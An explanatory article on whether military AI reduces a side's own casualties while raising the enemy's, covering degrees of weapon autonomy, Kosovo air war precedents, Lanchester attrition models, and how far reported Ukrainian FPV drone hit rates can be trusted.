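# Military AI that saves a side's own soldiers while killing more of the enemy, and the arms races it drives

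## What the claim is and the terms it uses

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work in war which soldiers and analysts would otherwise do, such as spotting a tank in a camera image, keeping a drone on course towards it, or sorting intelligence reports into a list of possible targets. Armed forces have adopted it quickly in the 2020s, most visibly in the war in Ukraine. Much of its appeal is the prospect of reducing a side's own casualties while increasing the enemy's.

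That promise contains two claims. AI may lower a side's own casualties by keeping its people out of reach of enemy weapons, and it may raise the enemy's casualties by making each weapon more likely to hit. Either effect can occur without the other, though people tend to speak of them as one because a single machine can produce both. A robot that carries ammunition to a trench spares the soldier who would have carried it and harms nobody on the other side. Aiming software on a drone kills more of the enemy, but the drone's pilot still sits in the same dugout and is safer only to the extent that he faces fewer opponents.

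A casualty is a soldier killed, wounded or missing, so a platoon with two dead and five wounded has taken seven casualties but only two fatalities. The loss ratio is the enemy's casualties divided by one's own over the same period. An army that inflicts 600 casualties while suffering 200 has a loss ratio of 3, and it could reach 6 either by halving its own casualties or by doubling the enemy's. Because the ratio alone does not show which of these happened, it is weak evidence about what a given technology did.

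Exposure measures how many of a side's own people are within reach of enemy weapons, and for how long. If ten soldiers spend an hour each night driving supplies under enemy drones, a truck with nobody aboard removes ten soldier-hours of exposure a night, less any that its remote driver still faces. Lethality means the casualties or destroyed targets that a force inflicts, either per weapon used or per unit of time. First-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, cheap attack drones whose operators see through an onboard camera, provide a per-weapon example. Kirichenko (2025), an analyst at the Henry Jackson Society in London, puts the strike accuracy of Ukraine's FPV drones at 30 to 50 percent without AI and around 80 percent with it. If those figures are right, AI multiplies each drone's lethality by about 1.6 to 2.7. Kirichenko gives no source for them, so they are better treated as an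 illustration than as a measurement of AI's effect.

An arms race is a military build-up in which each side responds to the other's efforts. Ukraine, which was outnumbered, turned to drones early in the war and, according to Kirichenko, forced Russia to do the same. Jamming then pushed both armies towards drones controlled through fibre-optic cables. Strategic stability means that no side feels pressure to strike first or escalate, even in a crisis. It is weak when a government believes it has only minutes to launch its nuclear missiles before incoming ones destroy them in their silos. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described that pressure on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

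### Degrees of autonomy

The phrase "AI weapon" covers machines that have little in common. At one extreme are machines run by remote control. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) described the drones then in the news as aircraft that a person flew from a distance, with software doing little and a human operator controlling every use of a weapon. Such aircraft are called "uncrewed" because nobody is aboard, whether or not software makes any of their choices.

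Terminal guidance software steers a weapon over the last stretch to its target, which a person has usually chosen. It matters most under electronic warfare, when the enemy jams or fakes the radio and satellite signals that weapons and operators depend on. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), gives the example of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area and destroys itself in its attack). Earlier versions could pursue a selected target after losing the data link, but operators mostly flew them by hand and gave up control only for the final dive. The Pentagon classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it can engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

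An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's definition, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces, expressly includes weapons that a supervisor can override. The category does not require modern AI. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars on its own in the early 1990s, and according to Just Security it arguably meets the Pentagon's definition. A more recent example is the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that appeared in February 2025 and reportedly uses AI to carry out every step from perceiving a target to striking it, without an operator.

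The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is hard to draw in practice. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a person or the software selected those targets, and whether the commander who approved the attack is responsible for a mistake.

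Engineering does not settle a weapon's degree of autonomy either. The American company Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another. Anduril has marketed the Altius as a weapon that an operator supervises, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack. A change of orders could alter the same aircraft's degree of autonomy overnight. US policy does not forbid such a change as firmly as many people suppose. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and commentators often cite a Pentagon rule that a human must be "in the loop", but no such rule exists. The actual standard requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition.

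Decision-support systems are programs that gather intelligence and propose or rank targets, while people decide whether to strike. They do not belong on this scale, though public debate often puts them there. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on defence technology policy at the Pentagon, explain the difference in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026) by dividing a military operation into stages. Leaders first decide to begin the operation. Staffs then work out what to attack, and some militaries use decision-support software at this stage, as US Central Command did in the war in Iran. Forces use a weapon only after that, and it may be autonomous to a high degree, a low degree or not at all. A pilot may therefore use an ordinary bomb to strike a target that software proposed.

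Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people should ask how autonomous a weapon is, because asking whether it is autonomous misleads them. They note that partly autonomous weapons have a long history. The inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. built a light-chasing "electric dog" in 1916 and promised that the same principle would guide torpedoes. In Vietnam, American bombs steered themselves onto bridges that people had identified as targets. Since the 1980s, the Patriot missile system and the Navy's close-in guns have been able to detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human could. A yes-or-no definition puts some of these in the same category as a machine that selects whom to kill on its own.

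A ban needs a clear line, which a spectrum does not supply, and the Pentagon itself draws one at the selection of targets. For studying casualties, though, Horowitz and Kahn's spectrum is more useful, because each degree of autonomy affects a different quantity. Remote control lowers exposure, and did so before AI was involved. Terminal guidance raises the number of hits per drone, especially under jamming. Decision-support software can raise the number of targets a force strikes in a day. Full autonomy could let one operator launch many weapons at once, or leave the area after launch, so it might change both exposure and lethality. Crediting "AI" with a change in casualties without naming the degree of autonomy leaves the cause unclear.

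### Gatling, the drone and Kosovo

People hoped that better weapons would save soldiers' lives long before computers existed. Richard Gatling, who patented the first practical machine gun in 1862, explained his motive in a letter that HistoryNet dates to 1877. Living in Indianapolis early in the American Civil War, he had watched troops leave for the front and the sick, wounded and dead come back. Most of the dead had died of disease. He reasoned that if a gun could "enable one man to do as much battle duty as a hundred", it would largely remove the need for large armies, and fewer men would face battle and sickness (quoted in American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun*). In present-day terms, he expected armies to use higher lethality to reduce their soldiers' exposure.

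Gatling had assumed that governments would use the gun's added firepower to send fewer men, but they did not, and his letter left out the enemy's guns. He sold to almost anyone, including the British, the Austrians and the Russians, and had offered the gun to the Confederacy during the Civil War. While only one side had such weapons, the results were lopsided. In one encounter in 1879, according to American Heritage, a single British Gatling cut down 473 Zulus in a few minutes. By the First World War, weapons were far more lethal, but soldiers were no less exposed to them. Every army had automatic machine guns of a later design, and generals sent huge numbers of men against them in frontal attacks.

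Remotely flown aircraft had no pilot on board, so an enemy who shot one down destroyed a machine without killing anyone. Pilots were safer because they controlled the aircraft from a distance over a radio link. AI contributed little to this, since a person still flew the aircraft and fired its weapons.

Even with crewed aircraft, a side could keep its own losses very low. In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop Yugoslav forces' campaign against the Albanian majority in the province of Kosovo. NATO's *Kosovo Air Campaign (March-June 1999)* reports that the air strikes lasted 78 days and that allied aircraft made more than 38,000 flights, including 10,484 strike missions, with no allied fatalities. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Balkan Air War* reports that enemy fire brought down two aircraft and that rescuers recovered both pilots.

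Lambeth (2001), in *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, a study for the research organisation RAND, explains how this happened. NATO crews mostly bombed from above 15,000 feet (about 4,600 metres), out of reach of anti-aircraft guns and shoulder-fired missiles. Jamming and towed decoys protected them from larger missiles, and Serb crews kept their radars off much of the time because they risked being attacked. NATO also sent no ground troops into the fight. Its air commander, Lieutenant General Michael Short, admitted that zero losses was a primary goal in practice, though not officially.

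The same precautions made the bombing less effective against soldiers in the field. Serb units had no invasion to fear, so they scattered and hid their tanks, and Lambeth judges the attacks on mobile troops in Kosovo almost completely ineffective. The Humanitarian Law Center (2026), which lists the dead by name, records 275 members of the Yugoslav army and interior ministry killed in NATO attacks. That is about one for every 38 strike missions, though many of those missions targeted infrastructure rather than troops. Because NATO had no combat deaths, the ratio of enemy deaths to NATO deaths has no finite value, and it would make any technology NATO used look better than it was.

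The Humanitarian Law Center lists 450 civilians among the dead, far more than the number of Yugoslav soldiers and police. Lambeth attributes one of the bombing errors partly to the crews' altitude, which made it harder to tell military from civilian traffic. Protecting one's own soldiers in ways that shift danger to civilians or others is called risk transfer, and it happened in Kosovo without AI.

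Lambeth (2010) counts Kosovo among five campaigns between 1991 and 2003, from the Gulf War to the invasion of Iraq, in which air power prevailed with few friendly deaths on the ground. A side that controls the sky and fights a weaker opponent can expect few deaths of its own with or without AI. When such a side adds AI and again loses few people, the fair comparison is with campaigns like these, because a comparison with the trenches of 1916 would credit AI with what aircraft had already achieved.

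### From casualties to stability

Casualties matter beyond the battlefield because governments consider them before deciding how to fight. NATO's leaders ruled out a ground war over Kosovo largely because they expected losses that the US Congress and allied governments would not accept. They could keep up an air war because so few of their own people were at risk. General Wesley Clark, who commanded the alliance's forces, later wrote that the campaign could continue indefinitely only if the air fleet was protected.

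This suggests a chain of causes. Technology changes casualties, and leaders weigh the casualties they expect when deciding whether to use force. Rivals watch the results and field similar weapons, and their competition can then make crises less stable. None of these steps is automatic. The machine gun did not reduce casualties as Gatling had hoped, and a government may stay out of a war for reasons unrelated to its own casualties.

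The last step in the claim is that competition leads to instability, largely because of speed. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that commanders who want to keep people in control may have to automate anyway if their opponents' machines make faster decisions, even bad ones. He compares the danger to a stock-market "flash crash", in which trading programs react to one another within milliseconds. Exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too violently, but Scharre sees no good way to build one for a war.

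## How fewer exposed people and better aim change loss ratios

That chain starts with casualties, and a pair of equations from the First World War helps to show how technology changes them. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, set them out in articles of October 1914 that became part of his book *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). He wanted to know what an army gains by concentrating its forces. When men fought with swords, he reasoned, one man ordinarily faced one man, however many stood behind him. Riflemen can all fire at the same few opponents, so the smaller force comes under heavier fire, man for man, than it can return. Lanchester wrote this as:

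dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

A and B are the numbers of soldiers still fighting on sides A and B. dA/dt is the rate at which A changes over time t, and it has a minus sign because A falls. The constant b is B's killing rate, the number of A's soldiers that one soldier of B puts out of action per hour or per day, and a is A's killing rate. If b is 0.01 per hour, 1,000 soldiers on side B inflict ten casualties in the first hour.

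As the fight goes on, aA² and bB² both fall at a rate of 2abAB, so the difference aA² − bB² stays constant. The side that starts with the larger of the two quantities wins. This result is called Lanchester's square law because numbers are squared and killing rates are not. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives the example of a force whose soldiers are three times as effective as the enemy's but which still loses if the enemy has twice as many.

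### A worked example

Take two forces of 1,000 with equal killing rates. The constant is zero, so the two sides shrink together and destroy each other.

If A's weapons kill four times as fast as B's and b is 1, the constant is 4 × 1,000² − 1,000², or 3,000,000. When B has no soldiers left, 4A² must equal 3,000,000, so A has about 866 soldiers. A has lost 134 and B has lost 1,000, a loss ratio of about 7.5 to 1. The ratio exceeds 4 to 1 because soldiers B loses early can no longer shoot at A. In this model, better aim protects A's soldiers even if none of them are moved out of danger.

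Suppose next that machines hold 80 percent of A's exposed posts, meaning positions or jobs within the enemy's reach. If a machine fights as well as a soldier and draws the same fire, A still loses 134 posts, but people held only about 27 of them. The loss ratio in people rises to about 37 to 1. This is the product of two separate effects, since putting machines in 80 percent of the posts would have produced a ratio of 5 to 1 with the old weapons, and better aim without machines produced 7.5 to 1.

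The result depends heavily on how well the machines fight. Suppose A's soldiers have the improved weapons but its machines kill only at the old rate. MacKay shows that a mixed force's strength depends on its total number of units and their average effectiveness, which here is 1.6 instead of 4. A then loses about 388 posts and 78 people.

A commander could also lower exposure by sending fewer soldiers and leaving the other posts empty, as Gatling had hoped armies would. Under the square law, the remaining soldiers would need far better weapons to make up for the lost numbers. Lanchester supposed that one machine-gunner could do as much damage as sixteen riflemen and asked how many gunners could replace a battalion of 1,000. The answer is 250, rather than the 63 that simple division suggests, because the enemy can concentrate on each gunner the fire that four riflemen would have shared. Likewise,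 if Gatling's gun let one man do the work of a hundred, replacing 1,000 men would take 100 gunners, not ten. In the model, machines save lives by staying in the fight and taking hits, so if A simply withdrew 800 of its 1,000 soldiers and gave the other 200 the better weapons, B would wipe them out.

### When both sides adopt

If B acquires the same weapons and machines, both sides' killing rates are four times the old ones, so the loss ratio returns to 1 to 1. Each side initially loses posts four times as fast as before, but only one post in five holds a person, so the initial rate of human loss is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 of the old one. A's initial rate was 0.2 of the old one when it alone had the technology, so A has lost most of its saving.

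Whether daily casualties rise or fall depends on the factor by which killing rates have grown, multiplied by the share of posts that people still hold. If the product is above 1, more people are hit each day than before.

| Growth in both sides' killing rates | People hold 50% of posts | 25% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 times | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
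| 8 times | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

A small error in estimating what share of the targets are people can reverse the result. Erik Davis, a US Army colonel, stresses in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (2025) that drones need handlers, maintainers and recovery teams, and that more drones currently mean more people. If 800 machines need another 100 people within the enemy's reach, people make up 300 of 1,100 targets, or 27 percent. Multiplying that share by four gives 1.09, so the saving of a fifth becomes an increase of 9 percent.

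The total number of dead also depends on when the fighting stops. If neither side receives reinforcements and both fight to the end, each loses 200 people instead of 1,000, however fast the killing goes. But armies in a long war replace their losses. If both sides keep their posts filled, people keep dying at the same daily rate until the war ends. At 0.8 of the old rate, more people die in total if the war lasts more than a quarter longer than it otherwise would have.

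Short battles without reinforcements fall in between. If killing rates grow fourfold while people still hold half the posts, casualties start at twice the old rate, then slow down because fewer shooters remain. For a battle of a given length, the new technology lowers the toll only if each side would have lost more than about 46 percent of its force to the old weapons in that time, and most armies break off before losing that much.

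One-sided adoption may be worse for the two sides combined. In the example, B's casualty rate starts at four times its old level and A's at a fifth, so the combined rate slightly more than doubles. The loss ratio is most favorable to A when the most people are being hit per hour. But if both forces would otherwise have fought to the last soldier, A's advantage reduces the combined toll from 2,000 to 1,027.

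### Fire at an area and fire from cover

The square law applies when shooters on both sides know where their opponents are and can switch to a new target after each kill. The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) contrasts this with fighting in which each side knows only the enemy's general location. A gun crew that shells a wood hits more soldiers if the wood is full of them, so A's losses depend on A's own numbers as well as on B's:

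dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

The constants a and b now measure how effective each side's fire is against a given density of targets. The quantity aA − bB, without squares, stays constant, which gives the linear law. If A again has a fourfold advantage, it finishes with 750 of its 1,000 posts, and the loss ratio is 4 to 1 instead of 7.5 to 1. If machines fill 80 percent of the posts, A loses 50 people.

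Lower exposure still helps as much as before, although better aim now helps less. Under either law, replacing people with machines in four of every five posts cuts A's human losses to a fifth, as long as the enemy hits machines and people in proportion to their numbers. If the enemy learned to pick out the people, this benefit would shrink too.

Often only one side can hide. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) describes a mixed version of Lanchester's equations that the analyst Seymour Deitchman proposed for ambushes, in which the hidden side aims at soldiers it can see while its opponents fire into an area. If both sides have 1,000 soldiers and equal killing rates at the start, and only A hides, A loses 500 soldiers by the time B has lost everyone. The armies have identical weapons, so this 2-to-1 loss ratio comes from hiding, but an observer who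 saw only the casualty figures could easily attribute it to A's equipment.

Commanders can to some extent choose which law applies. Lanchester imagined 100 machine-gunners facing 1,200 riflemen. At long range, where both sides fire at areas, the riflemen lose sixteen men for every gunner and are certain to be beaten. He concluded that they should rush to close range, where each gunner becomes an individual target. Even if half the riflemen fell on the way, the remaining 600 would win. MacKay describes the opposite tactic of dispersing and disguising tanks, perhaps along the edge of a wood, to make the enemy fire blind. A force that spreads over twice the area halves its losses from unaimed fire.

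### Why drone war fits neither law well

In both of Lanchester's laws, the rate of fire depends on how many soldiers are present, but in a drone war it depends more on factories and pilots. If an army launches F drones a day, a share p of them hit, and each hit causes k casualties on average, it inflicts F × p × k casualties a day, regardless of how many infantrymen are in its trenches.

F has grown quickly in Ukraine. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports that Ukrainian manufacturers made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and that forecasts for 2025 exceeded 4.5 million. The Warsaw research institute OSW (2025) describes how early supply depended partly on volunteers who raised money and people who assembled drones in home workshops. That supply therefore had little to do with the size of the army. Most drones still need a human pilot for each flight, so when drones are plentiful,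 the number of trained pilots limits F. Software that let one pilot control several drones would raise it. Terminal guidance raises p, but finding out by how much requires measured hit rates.

Better aim protects A's soldiers much less if the drones that threaten them are flown by pilots several kilometres back. Under the square law, A's losses fell from 1,000 to 134 because dead opponents stopped shooting, but killing B's infantry does little to reduce the drone threat. If both sides' fire is fixed in this way, a fourfold advantage in aim produces a loss ratio of 4 to 1, as under the linear law. That advantage saves A's soldiers only if it ends the fighting sooner or if A's drones reach B's pilots.

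Turchin (2023), in *Empirically Testing Predictions of an Attrition Warfare Model*, rebuilt Lanchester's equations along these lines for the war in Ukraine. In his model, each country's production adds to a stock of weapons and ammunition, and its army uses up a fixed share of the stock each day. Enemy losses equal the amount used multiplied by its efficiency, meaning the casualties caused per unit of materiel. As an illustration, Turchin used figures of 5,000 shells fired a day by Ukraine and 20,000 by Russia. From an estimate of 75,000 Russian losses in about 450 days, he calculated one loss for every 30 Ukrainian shells. He then assumed the same efficiency for Russian shells.

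The assumption that both sides' shells are equally effective largely decides the outcome, because an army that fires four times as many must then inflict four times the losses. Paweł Krawczyk points out on his blog that by February 2024 the model put Ukraine's losses near 300,000 and Russia's at about a third of that, the reverse of most estimates. Turchin presented his numbers as a demonstration of method, to be replaced with better data after the war. The assumption is especially unhelpful for studying military AI, because better aim is supposed to change the number of casualties per weapon.

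Forecasts from such models remain fragile. In 2026 Turchin, in *Is Ukraine-Russia War Entering the End Game?*, still expected Ukraine's defeat, though he conceded that his model leaves out the shift to drones. He cited similar work by Warwick Powell, an adjunct professor in Queensland, who expected Ukraine's army to reach a tipping point between July and September 2026. In July, RAND's *Ukraine's Winning Strategy Against Russia* (2026) argued that Ukraine was winning by attrition. In a discussion of that argument, Small Wars Journal (2026) partly credited Ukraine's drone industry and specialised drone forces. RAND's piece is a commentary and does not test Powell's equations, but the opposite conclusions about the same summer show that the equations are of little use for forecasting without reliable inputs.

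Powell's inputs were very uncertain. *Formula developed by long-dead British polymath shows one side nearing defeat*, multipolaritypod's sympathetic account of his model, gives a range of 500 to 1,800 for Ukraine's daily casualties. Powell also combined unlike things into "lethal units", counting a soldier as 1, an armoured vehicle as 10 and a shell as 0.01. MacKay had warned against this two decades earlier, because it turns effectiveness into numbers, which the square law then squares. Adding drones to a headcount as fractions of a soldier is the same mistake. In MacKay's example, an army has 1,000 soldiers and 20 tanks. Counting each tank as 30 soldiers gives 1,600 units, and squaring that total overstates the army's fighting strength by 57 percent compared with the correct formula.

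Cover causes a further difficulty. Drone pilots usually work from trenches or deep inside buildings, while their targets have to move in the open. Davis calculates that one pilot flying a single drone at a time could attack an approaching tank six times before the tank came close enough to fire back, so the quality of the tank's gun would make no difference during those attacks. MacKay analysed a similar case, in which a small and very effective force faces so many opponents that it easily finds targets, while they cannot use their full numbers against it. At least early in the battle, the small force does about as well as the linear law would predict, even though both sides aim their fire.

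Drones also arrive in separate attacks, and defenders can shoot some of them down. To account for this, Davis uses the work of Wayne Hughes, a US Navy analyst who modelled missile exchanges between ships. In Hughes's model, the losses from one salvo equal the number of well-aimed missiles minus the number the defence stops, divided by the number of hits needed to destroy a target. Suppose ten vehicles can together stop 30 drones, and two hits put a vehicle out of action. If the enemy launches 60 drones and half are on target, the defence stops all 30. If better guidance puts 80 percent on target, 18 of the 48 get through and nine vehicles are lost. A moderate improvement in aim turns a failed attack into a near-total success, which neither of Lanchester's laws would produce. If the defenders could stop 50 drones, the same improvement would make no difference.

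Davis concludes that troops who mass within reach of enemy drones draw deadly fire. They have to stay dispersed until they have suppressed the enemy's drones and sensors, concentrate briefly to take an objective, and then disperse again. Davis thinks Lanchester's advice to concentrate holds only during that brief interval.

Killing rates also don't stay constant for long. Davis reports that Russia and Ukraine have often adapted to each other's electronic warfare in less than twelve weeks. A fourfold advantage might therefore disappear before anyone has enough data to estimate it.

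### Tests on historical battles

Armies built Lanchester's equations into their combat models in the late 1960s and early 1970s without testing them rigorously. In The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016), the historian Christopher Lawrence lists nine later tests on real ground combat. None established the square law, and he considers it settled that the equations should not be used for land warfare.

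Several of the tests used unusually detailed daily records from the Second World War. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that none of the basic laws fitted either battle particularly well or consistently beat the others. With suitable constants, quite different equations gave about the same result, which helps to explain why earlier researchers had disagreed about which equation was best. Ronald Fricker, in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998), had already rejected both the square and the linear law for the Ardennes.

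Evidence from the Korean War is more ambiguous. In *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, Hartley and Helmbold (1995) studied the campaign from Inchon to Seoul and found that a single square-law battle with constant killing rates did not fit the data. Three successive battles, with new rates every six or seven days, did fit, but so did three periods in which each side lost a constant number of soldiers a day, which is roughly what fixed production of drones would cause. Hartley and Helmbold regarded the square law as neither proved nor disproved.

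Iwo Jima is the best evidence for Lanchester's square law. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, compared several equations with the daily number of American troops in action during the 1945 battle. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the square law scored 0.994 and the linear law 0.903. The square law fits closely, but nobody has daily figures for the Japanese, only a starting strength of 21,500 and a final number close to zero. Many equations between and around the standard laws also scored above 0.99. When Stymfal calculated the Japanese killing rate day by day, it varied widely and drifted downwards.

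At Iwo Jima, each Japanese defender put about five times as many opponents out of action per day as each American did, a larger gap than the fourfold advantage in the worked example. The defenders had caves, concrete positions, months to prepare and mortars already aimed at the beaches, but no software. A similar gap in a war fought with drones may therefore have causes other than the drones.

Lanchester expected his square law to work best at sea and in the air, where gunners aim at individual ships and aircraft. But Horwood, MacKay and Price examined several air campaigns and found that air combat does not follow the law either, and that attackers and defenders follow different patterns. There is also evidence against Lanchester's contrast between ancient and modern fighting. According to the Dupuy Institute, the relationship between force ratios and casualty ratios was much the same in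 battles from 1600 to 1900 as in those from 1904 to 1991.

MacKay cites Dean Hartley's analysis of many battles, which found that a force's own size affected its casualties at least as strongly as the enemy's size did. In equations that fit this pattern, effectiveness matters more than numbers, but the same fourfold advantage in killing rate produces a loss ratio of only about 3 to 1. The worked example's 7.5 to 1 is therefore near the top of what such an advantage might produce, and the equations are more useful for showing which quantities interact than for predicting a ratio.

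### What to measure in a real war

Measuring loss ratios requires reliable casualty counts for both sides, which are hard to get. *Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases*, a statistical study of 4,609 reports from the war in Ukraine, finds that both sides probably overstate the enemy's losses and that Russian sources understate Russia's own. These errors multiply, so an army that overstates enemy losses by half and reports only half of its own turns a true ratio of 1 to 1 into 3 to 1. Researchers therefore need sources that neither army controls, such as obituaries and cemetery records. They also need to count deaths separately from wounds, because faster evacuation can reduce deaths without changing total casualties.

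To measure the effect of better aim, researchers would need the number of drones launched, the number that hit and the casualties per hit, with and without guidance software. They would have to compare attacks on similar targets in the same weeks under the same jamming, or a change in electronic warfare will look like an effect of the software. If some brigades receive the software a month before similar brigades on the same part of the front, comparing the two groups during that month gives better evidence than comparing one year with the next. Researchers would also need to know which side was attacking and how well the defenders had dug in.

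Measures of exposure have to include pilots, mechanics and recovery crews. Researchers also need to count the machines that the enemy destroys in posts that soldiers used to hold. A lost machine does not necessarily mean a saved life, because commanders may send robots on journeys they would never have ordered a soldier to make. Ukraine already collects battlefield data to make attrition more efficient, under an initiative of the minister Mykhailo Fedorov that Small Wars Journal calls the "mathematics of war". Drone video is good evidence of hits on the enemy, but it does not show the driver who stayed in a shelter because a robot made the trip. Evidence of that has to come from units' rosters and supply logs.

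## Weapons that guide themselves to the target

Most FPV drones miss when a pilot flies them by hand, so terminal guidance could raise p, the share that hit, by a lot. Front-line operators interviewed for Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, March 2025) estimated that most FPV missions succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time. How much software can raise these rates depends on why the other drones fail.

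### How a strike proceeds

An AI-assisted drone strike begins the same way as a manual one. Someone finds a target, often by watching video from a reconnaissance drone. A crew then launches an attack drone, and its pilot flies it towards the target using the onboard camera.

*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (NPR, 2026) gives an eyewitness account of a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, an FPV drone with a guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. When the monitor showed that the software had locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick, and the drone, which carried no explosive, flew itself to the car. The software takes over from the pilot for roughly the last 500 metres of such a flight.

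Once the software has locked on to a target, it tracks the target in the camera's picture and steers the drone towards it. It needs no further instructions, so the attack can continue if the radio link breaks. *Ukranian Drones*, an account of fighting in 2025, describes a pilot named Lipa who handed a Bumblebee drone over to its software above a building that Russian soldiers were using. Drones under human control had missed, but this one hit an outside wall even though the signal failed during its descent. Nobody could tell whether the explosion hurt anyone, but Lipa expected the Russians to move elsewhere, which would help his side even without casualties.

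Target recognition is a separate function that searches the picture for shapes resembling vehicles or people and marks them for the pilot, who may not have noticed them. According to CSIS, its range averages about one kilometre in combat and can reach two in ideal conditions.

The table lists the main ways a manually flown drone fails. It draws on Bondar's interviews and on *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025), an account by a former Slovak officer who spent six months on a Ukrainian FPV team.

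| Step | What defeats a manually flown drone | What software changes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and choosing a target | Decoys, camouflage, a tired crew | Recognition helps at times, but decoys can fool it too |
| Flight to the area | Jamming near the front line, other drones on the same frequency | Little, because the target is not yet in view |
| Last few hundred metres | A jammer beside the target, or a hill or building that blocks the signal | Removes the problem if the lock came first |
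| Steering into the target | Poor pilot, delayed picture, moving target | Removes much of it |
| Any step in the air | Fog, rain, snow, darkness | Nothing, if the camera shows no target |
| Impact | A warhead that does not explode | Nothing |

The fourth row matters more than it may seem, because Bondar's interviewees reported signal delays of two or three seconds. A vehicle moving at 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so even a good pilot is steering at a place the vehicle has left. Software on the drone avoids that delay and also reduces the skill a pilot needs. Jajcay describes a basic course of about five weeks whose graduates still needed practice, whereas a soldier can learn to use the automatic functions in half an hour to a day, according to CSIS.

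### How far to trust the hit rates

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Bondar's study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, so the figures are estimates by people who use or sell the equipment, not results from a controlled trial. The study calls the improvement three- to fourfold, which is right only if the starting rate was near 20 percent, since a rise from 15 to 75 percent is fivefold.

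If every drone has the same independent chance p of hitting, a crew needs an average of 1/p drones per hit, or 6.7 drones at 15 percent and 1.3 at 75 percent. For a 90 percent chance of at least one hit, the crew needs 15 drones at 15 percent and two at 75 percent. CSIS's estimate that one or two drones per target can replace eight or nine implies a slightly lower starting rate of 11 to 12 percent. These calculations underestimate how many manually flown drones a crew needs when a jammer is near the target, because whatever stopped the first drone will probably stop the next ones too.

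Needing fewer drones per hit can also reduce the crew's exposure. Jajcay's team took about 15 minutes from request to strike in good conditions, so cutting the flights per hit from 6.7 to 1.3 cuts the time per hit from about 100 minutes to 20. A crew that stops after one hit then spends a fifth as long within the enemy's reach. A crew that keeps flying all day is as exposed as before but hits five times as many targets. The same software can therefore save the side's own soldiers or kill more of the enemy's, depending on the crew's orders.

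Other published figures support CSIS's, but they come from similar sources. DroneXL (2026) cites preliminary data from brigades showing that the TFL-1 module raised the hit rate from 20 to 80 percent. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded the module's maker, The Fourth Law, told NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective", but the data for the module show a fourfold increase in the hit rate.

Jajcay's own statistics give a different baseline. In 43 percent of his team's flights, the drone reached the right target and exploded. The rate falls to between 20 and 30 percent if it includes missions the team declined because of weather, faults or interference. One team in one sector with heavy fighting is a small sample, but Jajcay had nothing to sell and also reported what went wrong.

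Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent of the flights. Ukrainian jamming and interference from other drones accounted for about 6 percent, and in about 10 percent the drone hit but the warhead failed. Pilot error, flat batteries and everything else accounted for roughly another 10 percent. If software had rescued every drone lost to jamming or interference, 90 of 100 would have reached the target instead of 53, and about 73 would have exploded, assuming the same proportion of duds. That rate is within CSIS's range, but it is only 1.7 times the team's actual rate of 43 percent. If software had rescued half of those drones, the rate would have been 58 percent.

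The starting rate therefore matters as much as the final one, and it varies widely. DroneXL repeats a New York Times estimate that jamming makes about 90 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones crash before they reach their targets, three times the share that Jajcay recorded. A crew that keeps its drones on the ground when it expects jamming will have a far better record than one that flies identical drones anyway.

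Counting only some flights can also raise the final rate. If half of all drones never get close enough to lock on, and 80 percent of those that lock on hit the target, a manufacturer who counts only the locked flights can truthfully report 80 percent, even though only 40 percent of all the drones hit. The definition of a hit is also loose. Bondar's operators expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", which probably means hitting the tank but not necessarily its weak point.

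A fivefold rise in hits does not mean a fivefold rise in casualties. Most of Jajcay's flights were second strikes on targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit, and a more accurate second strike on a wrecked vehicle adds little to the enemy's losses. Fewer than 10% of his team's missions did something no other weapon could have done.

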